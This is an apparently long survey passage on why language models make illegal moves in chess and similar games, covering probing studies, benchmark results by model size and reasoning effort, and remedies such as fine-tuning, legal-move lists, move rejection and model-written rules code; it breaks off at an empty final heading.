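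### Does the model have the right board inside it?

A model might represent the board correctly and still give an illegal move. Researchers look for such a representation with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text) and predicts a fact about the board, such as what stands on e4. If the probe succeeds on games it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it.

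*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) showed that simple prompts can test some of a model's board tracking without a probe. For example, a researcher can give the model a list of moves followed by a start square and see which end square it predicts. If only a bishop could reach that end square, the model probably represents a bishop on the start square.

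The best-known work on probes uses Othello, in which each move places a disc and flips the opponent's discs caught in a line between it and another disc of the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter transformer on lists of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or the shape of the board. More than 99% of its predicted moves were legal. According to the summary in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), small neural networks used as probes recovered the contents of the squares with error rates as low as 1.7%, while simpler linear probes had error rates above 20%.

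Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had used the wrong labels. The network represents discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With player and opponent labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth of its eight layers onward.

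Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended the method to chess with a network trained on real games. Linear probes found the board in this network too. Karvonen also edited the internal board by changing the activations, as Li and colleagues had done in Othello. Such edits give stronger evidence than a probe alone that the representation is real, because they test whether it affects the network's moves.

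The result depends on the training data. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared an Othello network trained on random games with one trained on championship games. If two different lists of moves lead to the same board, exactly the same continuations are legal after both, so a network that tracks the board should treat them alike. If the boards differ, it should be able to tell them apart:

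| Training games | Treats the same board alike | Distinctions it draws that are real | Real distinctions it draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The network trained on championship games had apparently learned which moves tend to follow which sequences, without a consistent representation of the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that most of the network's games became invalid when other legal moves replaced even a small fraction of its own. The test didn't include general language models, but they also learn mostly from games that people chose to record, so the same weakness may help explain their illegal moves on unfamiliar boards.

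More recent work casts doubt on whether networks use the board states that probes find in them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and had each play against a program that made only legal moves, chosen to provoke an illegal reply. When the program chose the moves most likely to draw an illegal reply, every network trained on random games made an illegal move in at least 97% of its games.

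In another version, the program chose the moves that would make the board decoded by the probe as inaccurate as possible. If the network relied on that board, these moves should have caused it to make many illegal moves. Against the 12 networks trained on random games, they were less effective at doing so than random play. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks, the board found by the probe has no causal role in choosing the next move. This conflicts with the editing experiments in Othello and chess, possibly in part because the networks were trained differently or probed at different layers.

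Cao and colleagues looked for signs of illegality itself in Li and colleagues' Othello network. The probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, playing where no disc would flip, and playing a move that only the opponent could make.

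They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the network's activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, it rated the illegal one more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But this detector uses activations from after the move has entered the game record, so it doesn't show that the network could have detected that the move was illegal before choosing it.

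### Impossible boards in tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe study used very small general language models, which are closer to the models in the earlier tests. Nagar and Tan collected 5,000 boards that no legal game can reach and compared them with reachable ones. Probes of the models' activations separated the two kinds perfectly at every layer tested. The models nevertheless played on the unreachable boards exactly as they did on the reachable ones, choosing empty squares.

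This evidence is weaker than it may seem because, as Nagar and Tan note, the perfect separation partly reflects the number of pieces. X moves first, so a reachable board has either equal numbers of X and O or one extra X. There are 19,683 ways to fill the nine squares with X, O or nothing, and only 5,478 of them are reachable. About 96% of the other 14,205 have an impossible number of Xs and Os. A probe that only counted pieces would therefore do very well, without any information about how a game unfolds.

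Training also gave the models no reason to report an impossible board, because it rewarded them for playing legal or good moves and never for such reports. Nagar and Tan therefore call the result illustrative and don't treat it as evidence about whether the models had learned the rules. An impossible board also differs from an illegal move, and the models chose ordinary moves on these boards.

Another of their experiments shows that the models use information about the board. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves, ran the model on one board and replaced some of its activations with those from the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 when they changed nothing. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. So a probe can find information in a layer where changing it doesn't affect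 the move. To show that a general model makes an illegal move despite having the right board, an experiment would have to find the correct board in the layers that determine the model's choice.

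## Do larger models or longer reasoning remove illegal moves?

Longer reasoning removes most illegal moves, but not all. In ordinary chess games in late 2026, the strongest models gave a legal move on the first attempt about 98% to 99.8% of the time. Larger models also tend to break the rules less often, but few tests isolate the effect of size. Newer models are not reliably better than older ones when they answer without reasoning.

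A model can be scaled up by giving it more parameters, replacing it with a newer generation, or letting it write more reasoning tokens before each move. These changes usually come together, and companies seldom publish the sizes of their models. Reasoning effort is the easiest to isolate because a tester can adjust it without changing the model. When Pleiss and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort, its illegal-move rate on random boards fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 does not isolate reasoning in the same way, because the two models are the same size but also differ in training.

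### LLM Chess

*LLM CHESS*, by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, is the widest comparison. Each model played 30 games as Black against a program that played random legal moves. Because the opponent was so weak, the games mainly tested whether a model could finish a game.

The harness started a new conversation for every move, without a record of earlier moves, and offered three commands: show the board, list the legal moves, or make a move. The model had three attempts to give a valid command at each step, and ten steps to make its move. If it exceeded either limit, it lost the game. A game that reached 100 moves by each side was a draw.

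Kolasani and colleagues call these losses instruction errors and report that they ended 71.9% of games for non-reasoning models and 24.4% for reasoning models. The paper describes these figures as averages over the 44 models that won or drew at least one game, but they match its full results only if they also include 35 models that lost every game through instruction errors. For the 44 models alone, the averages are about 41% for non-reasoning models and 9% for reasoning models.

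Reasoning models did much better than direct-answer models on either calculation, but the two groups overlapped. The direct-answer models GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2.5-Max lost no games through instruction errors, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 58% and 30% of their games that way.

Instruction errors include much more than illegal moves. In an analysis of 76 models, the models gave about 123 responses per 1,000 moves that the harness couldn't read as a command, and made about 75 illegal moves per 1,000. They made some of these illegal moves after asking for the list of legal ones.

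DeepSeek-R1 seems to have struggled mainly with issuing the command. When Kolasani and colleagues passed its answers, along with two from GPT-4.1 mini, to a direct-answer GPT-4.1 model that issued the command instead, every game ran to its natural end. The score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%, counting a draw as half a win. GPT-4.1 mini scored only 30.4% alone, so the good moves probably came from R1.

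Higher reasoning effort raised the scores of all the models tested at more than one setting. These are the results against the random player, with between 38 and 159 games for each setting:

| Model | Score, low effort | Medium | High | Games lost through instruction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.3% | 100.0% | – | None |
| o1 | 78.7% | 91.2% | – | None |
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 84.3% | 96.1% | None |
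| Grok 3 Mini | 58.7% | – | 86.4% | None |
| o3-mini | 37.5% | 67.0% | – | 29% at low effort, 2% at medium |

Four of these five models lost no games through instruction errors even at low effort. Their higher scores at higher effort came from winning games they would otherwise have drawn, so only o3-mini's results show that longer reasoning made a model follow the rules better.

Kolasani and colleagues then had the strongest models play Dragon 1, an engine whose skill levels have ratings calibrated to Chess.com. They estimated an Elo of 758 for o3 at low effort, the highest in the study. The estimate fits the results poorly. A player with that rating should score about 94% against the engine's weakest level and 46% against level 5. In about 33 games at each level, o3 scored 82% and 72% against those two, and 3% against level 10.

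In another experiment, they removed the command that lists the legal moves. The table shows scores at low effort, from 30 games for each entry:

| What the model could see | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn board, legal moves on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| FEN, legal moves on request | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Drawn board and legal moves in the prompt, one command | 71.7% | 96.7% |

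Compared with the standard setting in the first row, removing the list cut Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7% to 36.7%, a drop too large to be chance. O4-mini's score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, but this rise is misleading because the test without a list also replaced the drawn board with FEN, which records castling rights. When both settings used FEN, removing the list lowered o4-mini's score from 95.0% to 86.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. These are game scores, so they are only indirect evidence of how often each model broke the rules.

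### More parameters

The best evidence about size comes from models of the same family, whose developers trained them in similar ways. LLM Chess includes several such families. The table shows the share of games that ended in instruction errors:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B: 100% | 70B: 47% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B: 83% and 100% (two versions) | 27B: 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B and 14B: 100% | 72B: 90% |
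| Gemma 3 | 12B: 100% | 27B: 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 14B: 100% | 32B: 100% |

The larger model never did worse, but in two of the five families it still failed in every game. With 30 games per model, a rate near 50% could be off by 18 percentage points. The two versions of Gemma 2 9B also differed by 17 points, despite having the same number of parameters.

The chess website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* reports a more direct measure, the share of moves that were legal on the first attempt. The models it tests are given the position as FEN and as a board diagram, plus the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. At minimal reasoning effort, 63.7% of GPT-5 mini's moves were legal on the first attempt over 243 games, compared with 91.9% of GPT-5's over 214 games. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, and they may also differ in training.

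The benefit of size seems to shrink among the strongest models. In the Game Arena chess games of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, Google's cheaper and presumably smaller model, was rated almost as high as Gemini 3 Pro (1297 compared with 1325), and both averaged under 0.2 failed attempts per game.

Very small models can fail almost completely. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model on a newly invented strategy game. When they answered in free text, 98% of both models' decisions were illegal or malformed. Before the test, the researchers had predicted a rate between 10% and 50%. The smallest model of known size also did worst at Ludo, although the models in that test came from different developers.

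### Newer generations without reasoning

The website's results for OpenAI models with reasoning absent, switched off or at its minimum show a large improvement over time, but not a steady one:

| Model | Released | Games | Legal on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | 299 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 199 | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 211 | 83.5% |
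| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 204 | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | August 2025 | 214 | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 59 | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 68 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 8 | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 20 | 93.1% |

GPT-4 did better than the two models that followed it, and GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.2. Similarly, without reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 made a legal move on 95.2% of first attempts, compared with 90.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, released six months later.

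The differences between weak and strong models are probably larger than these figures show. A second illegal move loses the game, so a model that often breaks the rules plays mostly opening moves, when legal moves are easiest to find. The website doesn't specify whether unreadable answers count as illegal.

The clearest exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in September 2023. Over 118 games, 99.6% of its first attempts at a move were legal, about the same rate as the best reasoning models of 2026. It was also the highest-rated model without reasoning. OpenAI built it to continue text rather than hold a conversation, so it could continue the record of a game. Perhaps it had also seen more chess games in training. Its results show that a model can play legally in ordinary games without written reasoning or the latest training methods.

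Whether a newer model does better than an older one of the same size can depend on the test harness. In LLM Chess, Llama 3 70B lost 47% of its games through instruction errors, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B lost 81% that way. In SPIN-Bench's chess games, the newer model made fewer illegal moves, at 1.6 per 100 turns compared with 4.5 for the older one.

### Longer reasoning

The chess website lists several models at more than one level of reasoning effort. The table gives the share of moves that were legal on the first attempt:

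| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.1% | – | – | 99.7% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | – | – | 99.7% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.4% | 94.6% | 97.9% | 98.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.1% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | – | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 94.6% | 93.8% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

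High effort removed about nine in ten of the illegal moves for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and almost four in five for Gemini 3 Flash.

More reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.5 made most of its gain at low effort and then got slightly worse, while GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well at every setting. GPT-5.5's decline from 98.0% to 96.8% may be due to chance or to different opponents, because the website doesn't give every setting the same opponents or positions. The test by Pleiss and colleagues is better controlled in this respect.

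Prompting a model for a longer answer is different from using a model trained to reason. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) compared prompts for several models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Kimi K2, which gave legal moves about half the time. Asking for calculation or a teacher's explanation made the answers much longer but did not consistently increase the share of legal moves. A longer explanation can also come after the move, too late to change it.

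Saplin, one of the developers of LLM Chess, had similarly noticed in the project's early experiments that models seemed to do even worse when the prompt told them to evaluate their options before moving. Most of those were direct-answer models, and none of the project's models had yet won a game against the random player.

With longer reasoning, a model may also fail by never reaching a move. In LLM Chess, o4-mini exceeded the ten-minute limit in 14 of 63 games against the engine at high effort, but in none of 73 games at low and medium effort. Four of six further games timed out even with an hour allowed. Kolasani and colleagues suspect the cause is OpenAI's servers or the way they handle high effort. They counted timeouts as losses against the engine but left them out of the results against the random player.

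Token limits can also disrupt play. In *LLMs and path autonomy*, Sereda had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play two games of chess in June 2026, both at high effort. GPT-5.5 won the first in 39 moves. In the second, it used up its token allocation partway through and fell back to random moves, and Claude won. Sereda gives no count of illegal moves, so the games are better evidence of the problems long reasoning can cause than of how well the models know the rules.

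The problem has affected larger tests too. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), models must find the single best move in each of 100 new positions. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budget without submitting an answer. Epoch AI then changed the harness to prompt a model to continue if its answer is cut off, and to require an immediate move once the budget is gone. The puzzles don't measure legality, since illegal moves and legal but inferior moves both count as wrong.

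### The newest models

The leaderboard page of *LLM CHESS* says that the better reasoning models of 2025 "nailed" both chess skill and following instructions. In its own results, this is true of o3 and o4-mini but not of DeepSeek-R1. The chess website has the most direct figures for models released in late 2026. These figures are from mid-November 2026 and include two older models for comparison. The rating estimates the model's strength on the scale of the chess site Lichess.

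| Model and effort | Released | Games | Legal on first attempt | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 27 | 99.2% | 1334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | February 2026 | 60 | 99.5% | 2037 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5% | 1996 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | September 2026 | 4 | 98.7% | 1783 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | October 2026 | 36 | 99.8% | 2025 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 13 | 99.8% | 2243 |
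| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 11 | 98.2% | 1867 |

The list didn't yet include GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that month.

The newest models play much better chess than o3 but don't follow the rules much more closely, because o3 already gave a legal move 99.2% of the time. The remaining differences are hard to measure with so few games. If Claude Fable 5.2's 11 games averaged 40 moves, its 98.2% legal-move rate is based on only about eight illegal attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 99.8% at medium effort and 98.0% at high effort, but it had played only one game at high effort.

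If each model made errors independently at its own rate, Gemini 4 Argon would play 40 moves without an illegal attempt in 92% of games, GPT-6 Astra in 82%, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 48%.

Results from ordinary games also don't carry over to unfamiliar boards. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 100.0% on the website over 22 games, but at moderate effort it broke the rules on about one in eight of Pleiss and colleagues' random boards. The newest models might do far better on such boards, but we can't tell from their results in full games.

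*ChessBench* (2026), a document that the chatbot Claude wrote in July 2026, reports "coherence" scores from a website called ChessBench. Each score is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. The document gives 0.915 for GPT-5.4 and 0.764 for Claude Fable 5, which would mean that at most 8.5% and 23.6% of their games contained an illegal move. These figures deserve little weight because the document doesn't describe the prompts, the number of games or the reasoning settings, and Claude may have copied the scores incorrectly.

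### Progress on other grids

Models have improved quickly at tracking objects on grids, a skill that legal play requires. In Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a model reads a description of a square board with particles on it and a list of 10 to 200 moves and rotations, then has to work out where a particle ends up or which way it faces. The board can also move and turn, carrying the particles with it. GPT-5 answered 73.9% of the 330 problems correctly, and GPT-5.4, released seven months later, answered 99%.

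Solving the grid problems is similar to working out a chess position from a list of moves. But every action in the list is allowed, and a particle that crosses the edge of the board reappears on the opposite side. The model never has to choose an action or decide whether a rule forbids it. The scores also don't predict legality in chess very well. GPT-4.1 solved 14.6% of the grid problems but gave legal chess moves on 89.8% of first attempts on the chess website.

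Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen even faster. The test consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% with an adapted harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The adapted harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, while the standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. In the standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort. It scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at low effort, and 62.7%, its best result, at maximum effort. In the adapted harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. Keeping earlier reasoning therefore helped more than reasoning longer at each step.

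ARC Prize found that Astra wrote notes in a compact symbolic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to come next. One note listed the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and the direction it faced. Similar notes after every move could help a model track the state of a chess game.

ARC-AGI-3, however, scores models on completing levels with few actions, not on how often they break known rules. An action that achieves nothing just adds to the action count. Trial and error is part of ARC-AGI-3, whereas a chess player has to rule out an illegal move before trying it.

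*TextCraft* (2026) offers slightly more direct evidence from a computer strategy game in which models command units by text. An attack order in this game is improper if its target is out of the units' sight. The three top-ranked models gave 19,925 attack orders in 270 games, and none had a target out of sight. Scripted checks also found no violations of the rules on terrain, movement speed or attack range. But this audit looked for wins that exploited faults in the game program, not for orders that the program refused, so it gives no overall rate of illegal orders to compare with the chess figures.

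## Can training, move lists or code make play legal?

Training on a single game makes most of a language model's moves legal, but not all. In Chinese chess, training raised a small model's share of legal moves from 1.2% to 95.2%, which would still leave at least one illegal move in most full games. Using a separate program to check legality works better, provided the program implements the rules correctly.

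The remedies differ in which part of the system applies the rules:

| Remedy | What applies the rules | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the game | The language model | The model gives an illegal move |
| Connection to an engine's network | The two networks together | The language model misreads the engine's network |
| List of legal moves | The test harness | The model picks a move that isn't on the list |
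| Rejection of illegal moves | The test harness | The model runs out of attempts |
| Rules that the model writes as code | The code | The code contains an error |

### Training a model on Chinese chess

Chen and colleagues built their model, Xiangqi-R1, from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 182,342 game records. They split the records into single positions, each paired with the move that the player chose, and trained the model in three stages:

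1. **Imitating moves.** The model went once through 5.1 million positions and learned to give the player's move without any explanation.
2. **Adding analysis.** It went three times through 52,900 positions with comments by human experts, and learned to assess the position as well as name a move.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote eight answers for each of 52,800 positions. A program scored the answers, and training made the better ones more likely.

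In the third stage, the score for the move itself was

$$R_{\text{move}} = r_{\text{legal}} + r_{\text{good}} + r_{\text{best}}$$

Each term is 1 if the move meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. As before, a "good" move is within 100 centipawns of Pikafish's first choice, the "best" move. A legal move that is 250 centipawns worse than Pikafish's choice scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, an illegal move scores 0, and the best move scores 3. The answer earns another point if it correctly identifies which side is ahead, and one more if it follows the required format. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing.

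The effect of giving a mediocre move a score of 1 depends on the other seven answers, because the training method (group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO) compares each answer with its group. If the other seven moves are illegal, the average move score is 0.125, and training makes the mediocre move more likely. If the other seven are all the best move, the average is 2.75, and training makes the mediocre move less likely. The reward therefore encourages legal moves while the model still makes many illegal ones, and good moves later.

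These are the results on the 2,800 test positions:

| Model | Legal, one attempt | Legal, three attempts | Good, one attempt | Best, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| After stage 1 | 92.2% | 93.6% | 44.9% | 19.4% |
| After stage 2 | 86.4% | 96.9% | 35.3% | 11.9% |
| After stage 3 | 95.2% | 97.2% | 46.1% | 18.1% |

Most of the gain came from training the model to imitate five million moves. Part of the gain may be better formatting, since the untrained model's failures may include answers that the grading program couldn't read. The share of legal moves fell in stage 2, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the harder task of giving an analysis as well as a move.

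Reinforcement learning then raised legality by almost nine percentage points, mostly because of the move reward. When Chen and colleagues left out that reward, legality reached only 87.4%, about one point above its level after stage 2. When they left out the analysis reward instead, it reached 94.6%.

The three-attempt score barely rose between stages 2 and 3, from 96.9% to 97.2%. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable in positions where it could already sometimes find a legal move. In about 3% of positions, three attempts still produced no legal move.

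Even at 95.2%, the model would play only about 14% of 40-move games without an illegal move, if its errors were independent.

The King had the lowest move success rate of any piece, at 85.9%, while Pawns and Rooks did well. Chen and colleagues attribute the King's low rate to checks and the rule that the two Kings may not face each other, both of which require the model to read the rest of the board correctly. However, players often move the King because it is in check, so the low rate may reflect the difficulty of those positions as much as the King's own rules.

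### Did the model learn the rules?

No outside program checks Xiangqi-R1's moves, so any ability to play legally comes from its own parameters. But its training and test positions come from the same collection of expert games, and Chen and colleagues describe splitting the data by position, not by game. Two positions one move apart could therefore end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set. The 95.2% figure is weak evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar positions, such as boards with randomly placed pieces.

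Some evidence suggests that the model did more than memorize positions. Its share of legal moves stayed near 95% whether the board held 5 pieces or 32, although endgame positions are much less likely than openings to recur exactly. The small chess network of Mészáros and colleagues also gave legal moves on 90% or more of boards unlike any in its training data, so training on one game can teach a model to follow the rules even in unfamiliar positions. That network learned from about a hundred times as many positions as Xiangqi-R1 did.

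A chess experiment in *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) suggests the opposite. Tang trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter network, on different sets of positions and tested it on checkmate puzzles. When trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions, it made legal moves 98.5% of the time in new puzzles, compared with 28.3% for a copy trained on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish.

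Tang concludes that the kind of position in the training data largely determines whether a chess model moves legally. However, the puzzle set was also 244 times as large, and the copy trained on it was trained for 20 times as long, so the amount of training could explain some or all of the difference.

### Other models trained on chess

*Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest legality rate for a language model fine-tuned on chess. The researchers created ChessLLM by fine-tuning the three-billion-parameter model OpenLLaMA on positions paired with Stockfish's best moves. ChessLLM gave a legal move on a single attempt 99.11% of the time. At that rate, about 70% of 40-move games would contain no illegal move, compared with 14% for Xiangqi-R1.

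This figure is hard to check because, as Tang notes, Zhang and colleagues did not release their code, data or trained model and didn't describe their method in enough detail to repeat it. Their 1788 Elo rating for the model comes from games in which it could sample ten answers per move, so it doesn't show how well the model plays when every illegal move counts. Tang puts the model's performance in those games at 1530.

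Reinforcement learning has also raised the share of legal moves in chess, though from a lower starting point. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tests one model after several kinds of training, using the same 100 positions each time. After imitation alone, 38% of its moves were legal. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised this to 52%. A version that first learned to reason in its internal activations instead of in words reached 61% after reinforcement learning. With only 100 positions, the difference between 52% and 61% could be chance.

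All the versions found Stockfish's best move only 9–10% of the time, so the model learned to make fewer illegal moves but not to play better. Improving legality alone is sometimes the goal. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes language models that imitate individual grandmasters, trained with reinforcement learning that rewards legal moves instead of strong ones so that each model keeps its grandmaster's style.

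Reinforcement learning seems to need a model that already finds some legal moves. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B made no meaningful progress at chess unless the prompt listed the legal moves. Chen and colleagues' method suggests why. Before any training, their model gave a legal move 1.2% of the time. If its attempts were independent, a group of eight answers would contain a legal move in only about 9% of positions. In the other 91%, every answer would score zero, leaving no better answer to reinforce. The five million examples in stage 1 removed this obstacle.

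A model that makes legal moves in single positions may still break the rules in full games. The Qwen3-8B model that Liu and colleagues trained on chess made illegal moves much more often in full games than in single positions.

### Connecting a language model to an engine

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a model that joins SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters, to a very strong chess-playing network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. The chess network takes the position as a FEN string. Extra layers let the language model use that network's internal activations as it writes, so it doesn't have to work out the board from text.

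At first, the language model can't make sense of those activations. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore kept both networks fixed and trained the connection between them on questions with answers that a program could check. The questions progressed from where the pieces stand to which moves are legal, and then to the position after as many as eight further moves. These are the accuracies on new questions:

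| Questions about | Current position | Position after further moves |
|---|---|---|
| Where the pieces are | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Legal moves, captures, checks and escapes from check | 98.97% | 96.07% |

Bhaskar and colleagues next trained Queen to explain its moves, starting with about 8,400 analyses by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The resulting version still recommended some illegal moves. In seven further rounds, it analysed the positions after its candidate moves and learned from the combined analysis. Stockfish helped filter out illegal and poor moves.

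The final model has an estimated rating of 2697, just below the 2730 of a typical grandmaster in fast games on Lichess. The estimate is based on 32 games against eight engines. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated rating of 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201.

To find out how much the engine's network contributed, Bhaskar and colleagues replaced it with a written list of every piece and its square. They did this with the first version of Queen, not the final one. That version was rated 1782 with the network, but lost all 32 games without it. The 514 rating in their table is only the value they assign to a model that loses every game. The share of tactical puzzles in which Queen's first move was not a serious mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. When they kept the network but skipped the question training, the share was 1.3%.

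Bhaskar and colleagues don't report how often Queen's moves are illegal. In ordinary positions from human games, 97.1% of its first moves were not serious mistakes. If that test counted illegal moves as serious mistakes, as seems likely, at most 2.9% were illegal.

Much of Queen's chess knowledge comes from the engine's network, which it needs to play at all. The language model still writes its move as text, though, and without an outside check, nothing in the design prevents it from writing an illegal one. Queen also doesn't simply copy the network's moves. In positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, it chose a different move 53.8% of the time.

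### Listing legal moves

The simplest remedy is to put the legal moves in the prompt, which removed most of the illegal answers on ChessArena's test positions. The test harness generates the list, so the model can play legally by copying a move from it, without knowing the rules.

A list of legal moves can change how a model plays. Liu and colleagues noticed that models with a list often picked a move without analysing the position first. Without a list, the same models went through the pieces, considered what each could do, and often found a better move. Liu and colleagues give examples from Qwen3 but don't measure how common this is. In full games the benefits may outweigh the harm, since Gemini 2.5 Pro in ChessArena and Grok 3 Mini in *LLM CHESS* both did better with a list.

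A list of legal moves also covers only the current turn, so it didn't stop the models that Chai and colleagues tested on Chinese chess from breaking the rules when looking ahead to later turns.

### Rejecting illegal moves

Many harnesses instead reject an illegal move and prompt the model for another. Tang tested whether explaining the error helps, using 600 positions from 300 checkmate puzzles. In one setting, the model had ten separate attempts at each position. In another, it had at most ten attempts, and a program checked each answer and gave the reason for any rejection. ChessGPT is a version of RedPajama that other researchers had trained on chess games, puzzles and websites.

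| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts, no feedback | Up to ten attempts, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 5.5% | 51.5% | 81.3% |
| RedPajama 3B | 19.3% | 50.8% | 95.3% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The figures are the share of positions where the model found a legal move, counting unreadable answers as failures. Feedback helped the two general models a lot but made little difference to the models trained on chess, which nearly always found a legal move within ten attempts even without it.

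Some of the gain may have other causes, because the setting with feedback also cleared the conversation when a model got stuck. Tang's program also used Stockfish to reject legal moves that were not good enough, and explained why.

Tang presents the outside check as an alternative to training on chess that takes fewer resources. With feedback and up to ten attempts, RedPajama found legal moves more often than the chess-trained ChessGPT-Base did in a single attempt. When both had ten attempts, ChessGPT-Base did slightly better. The check didn't change RedPajama, so without it the model would go back to finding legal moves 19.3% of the time.

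### Having the model write the rules as code

A language model can write a rules program for a game that doesn't already have one. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five randomly played games, including the legal moves at every step. Gemini then wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, carries out a chosen move and detects the end of the game.

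A test program compared this code with the records and sent any errors back to Gemini, which corrected the code until it passed every test or the number of requests reached 500. During play, a search program used the code to try out possible continuations and choose a move, without further input from Gemini.

Lehrach and colleagues checked the finished code on 10,000 steps from new games. They also had the search program play Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to choose its moves directly, with the same rules and game records but no list of legal moves. Each pair played 200 games:

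| Game | Accuracy of the code | Games Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (a new variant) | 100% | 0 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 3 |
| Generalised chess (a new variant) | 100% | 189 |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 200 |

The search program never forfeited in these 1,000 games. Gemini could therefore write correct code for a new chess variant that it almost never played legally itself. It got the code right after only about five requests on average. However, forfeits don't measure only illegal moves, because a player also forfeited if its program crashed or its time ran out.

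The method was much less reliable in games with hidden information. For the card game gin rummy, Gemini used all 500 requests, and its code still got only about three-quarters of the test steps right. The search program forfeited 94% of its games against an opponent that used the true rules. In a new game called Hand of War, the code was about 98% accurate, but the search program forfeited 11 of 100 games against Gemini when it moved first and 39 of 100 when it moved second. In these games, the program also needs code that guesses the hidden information, so some forfeits may not have come from mistakes about the rules.

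### Checking the model's own moves with code

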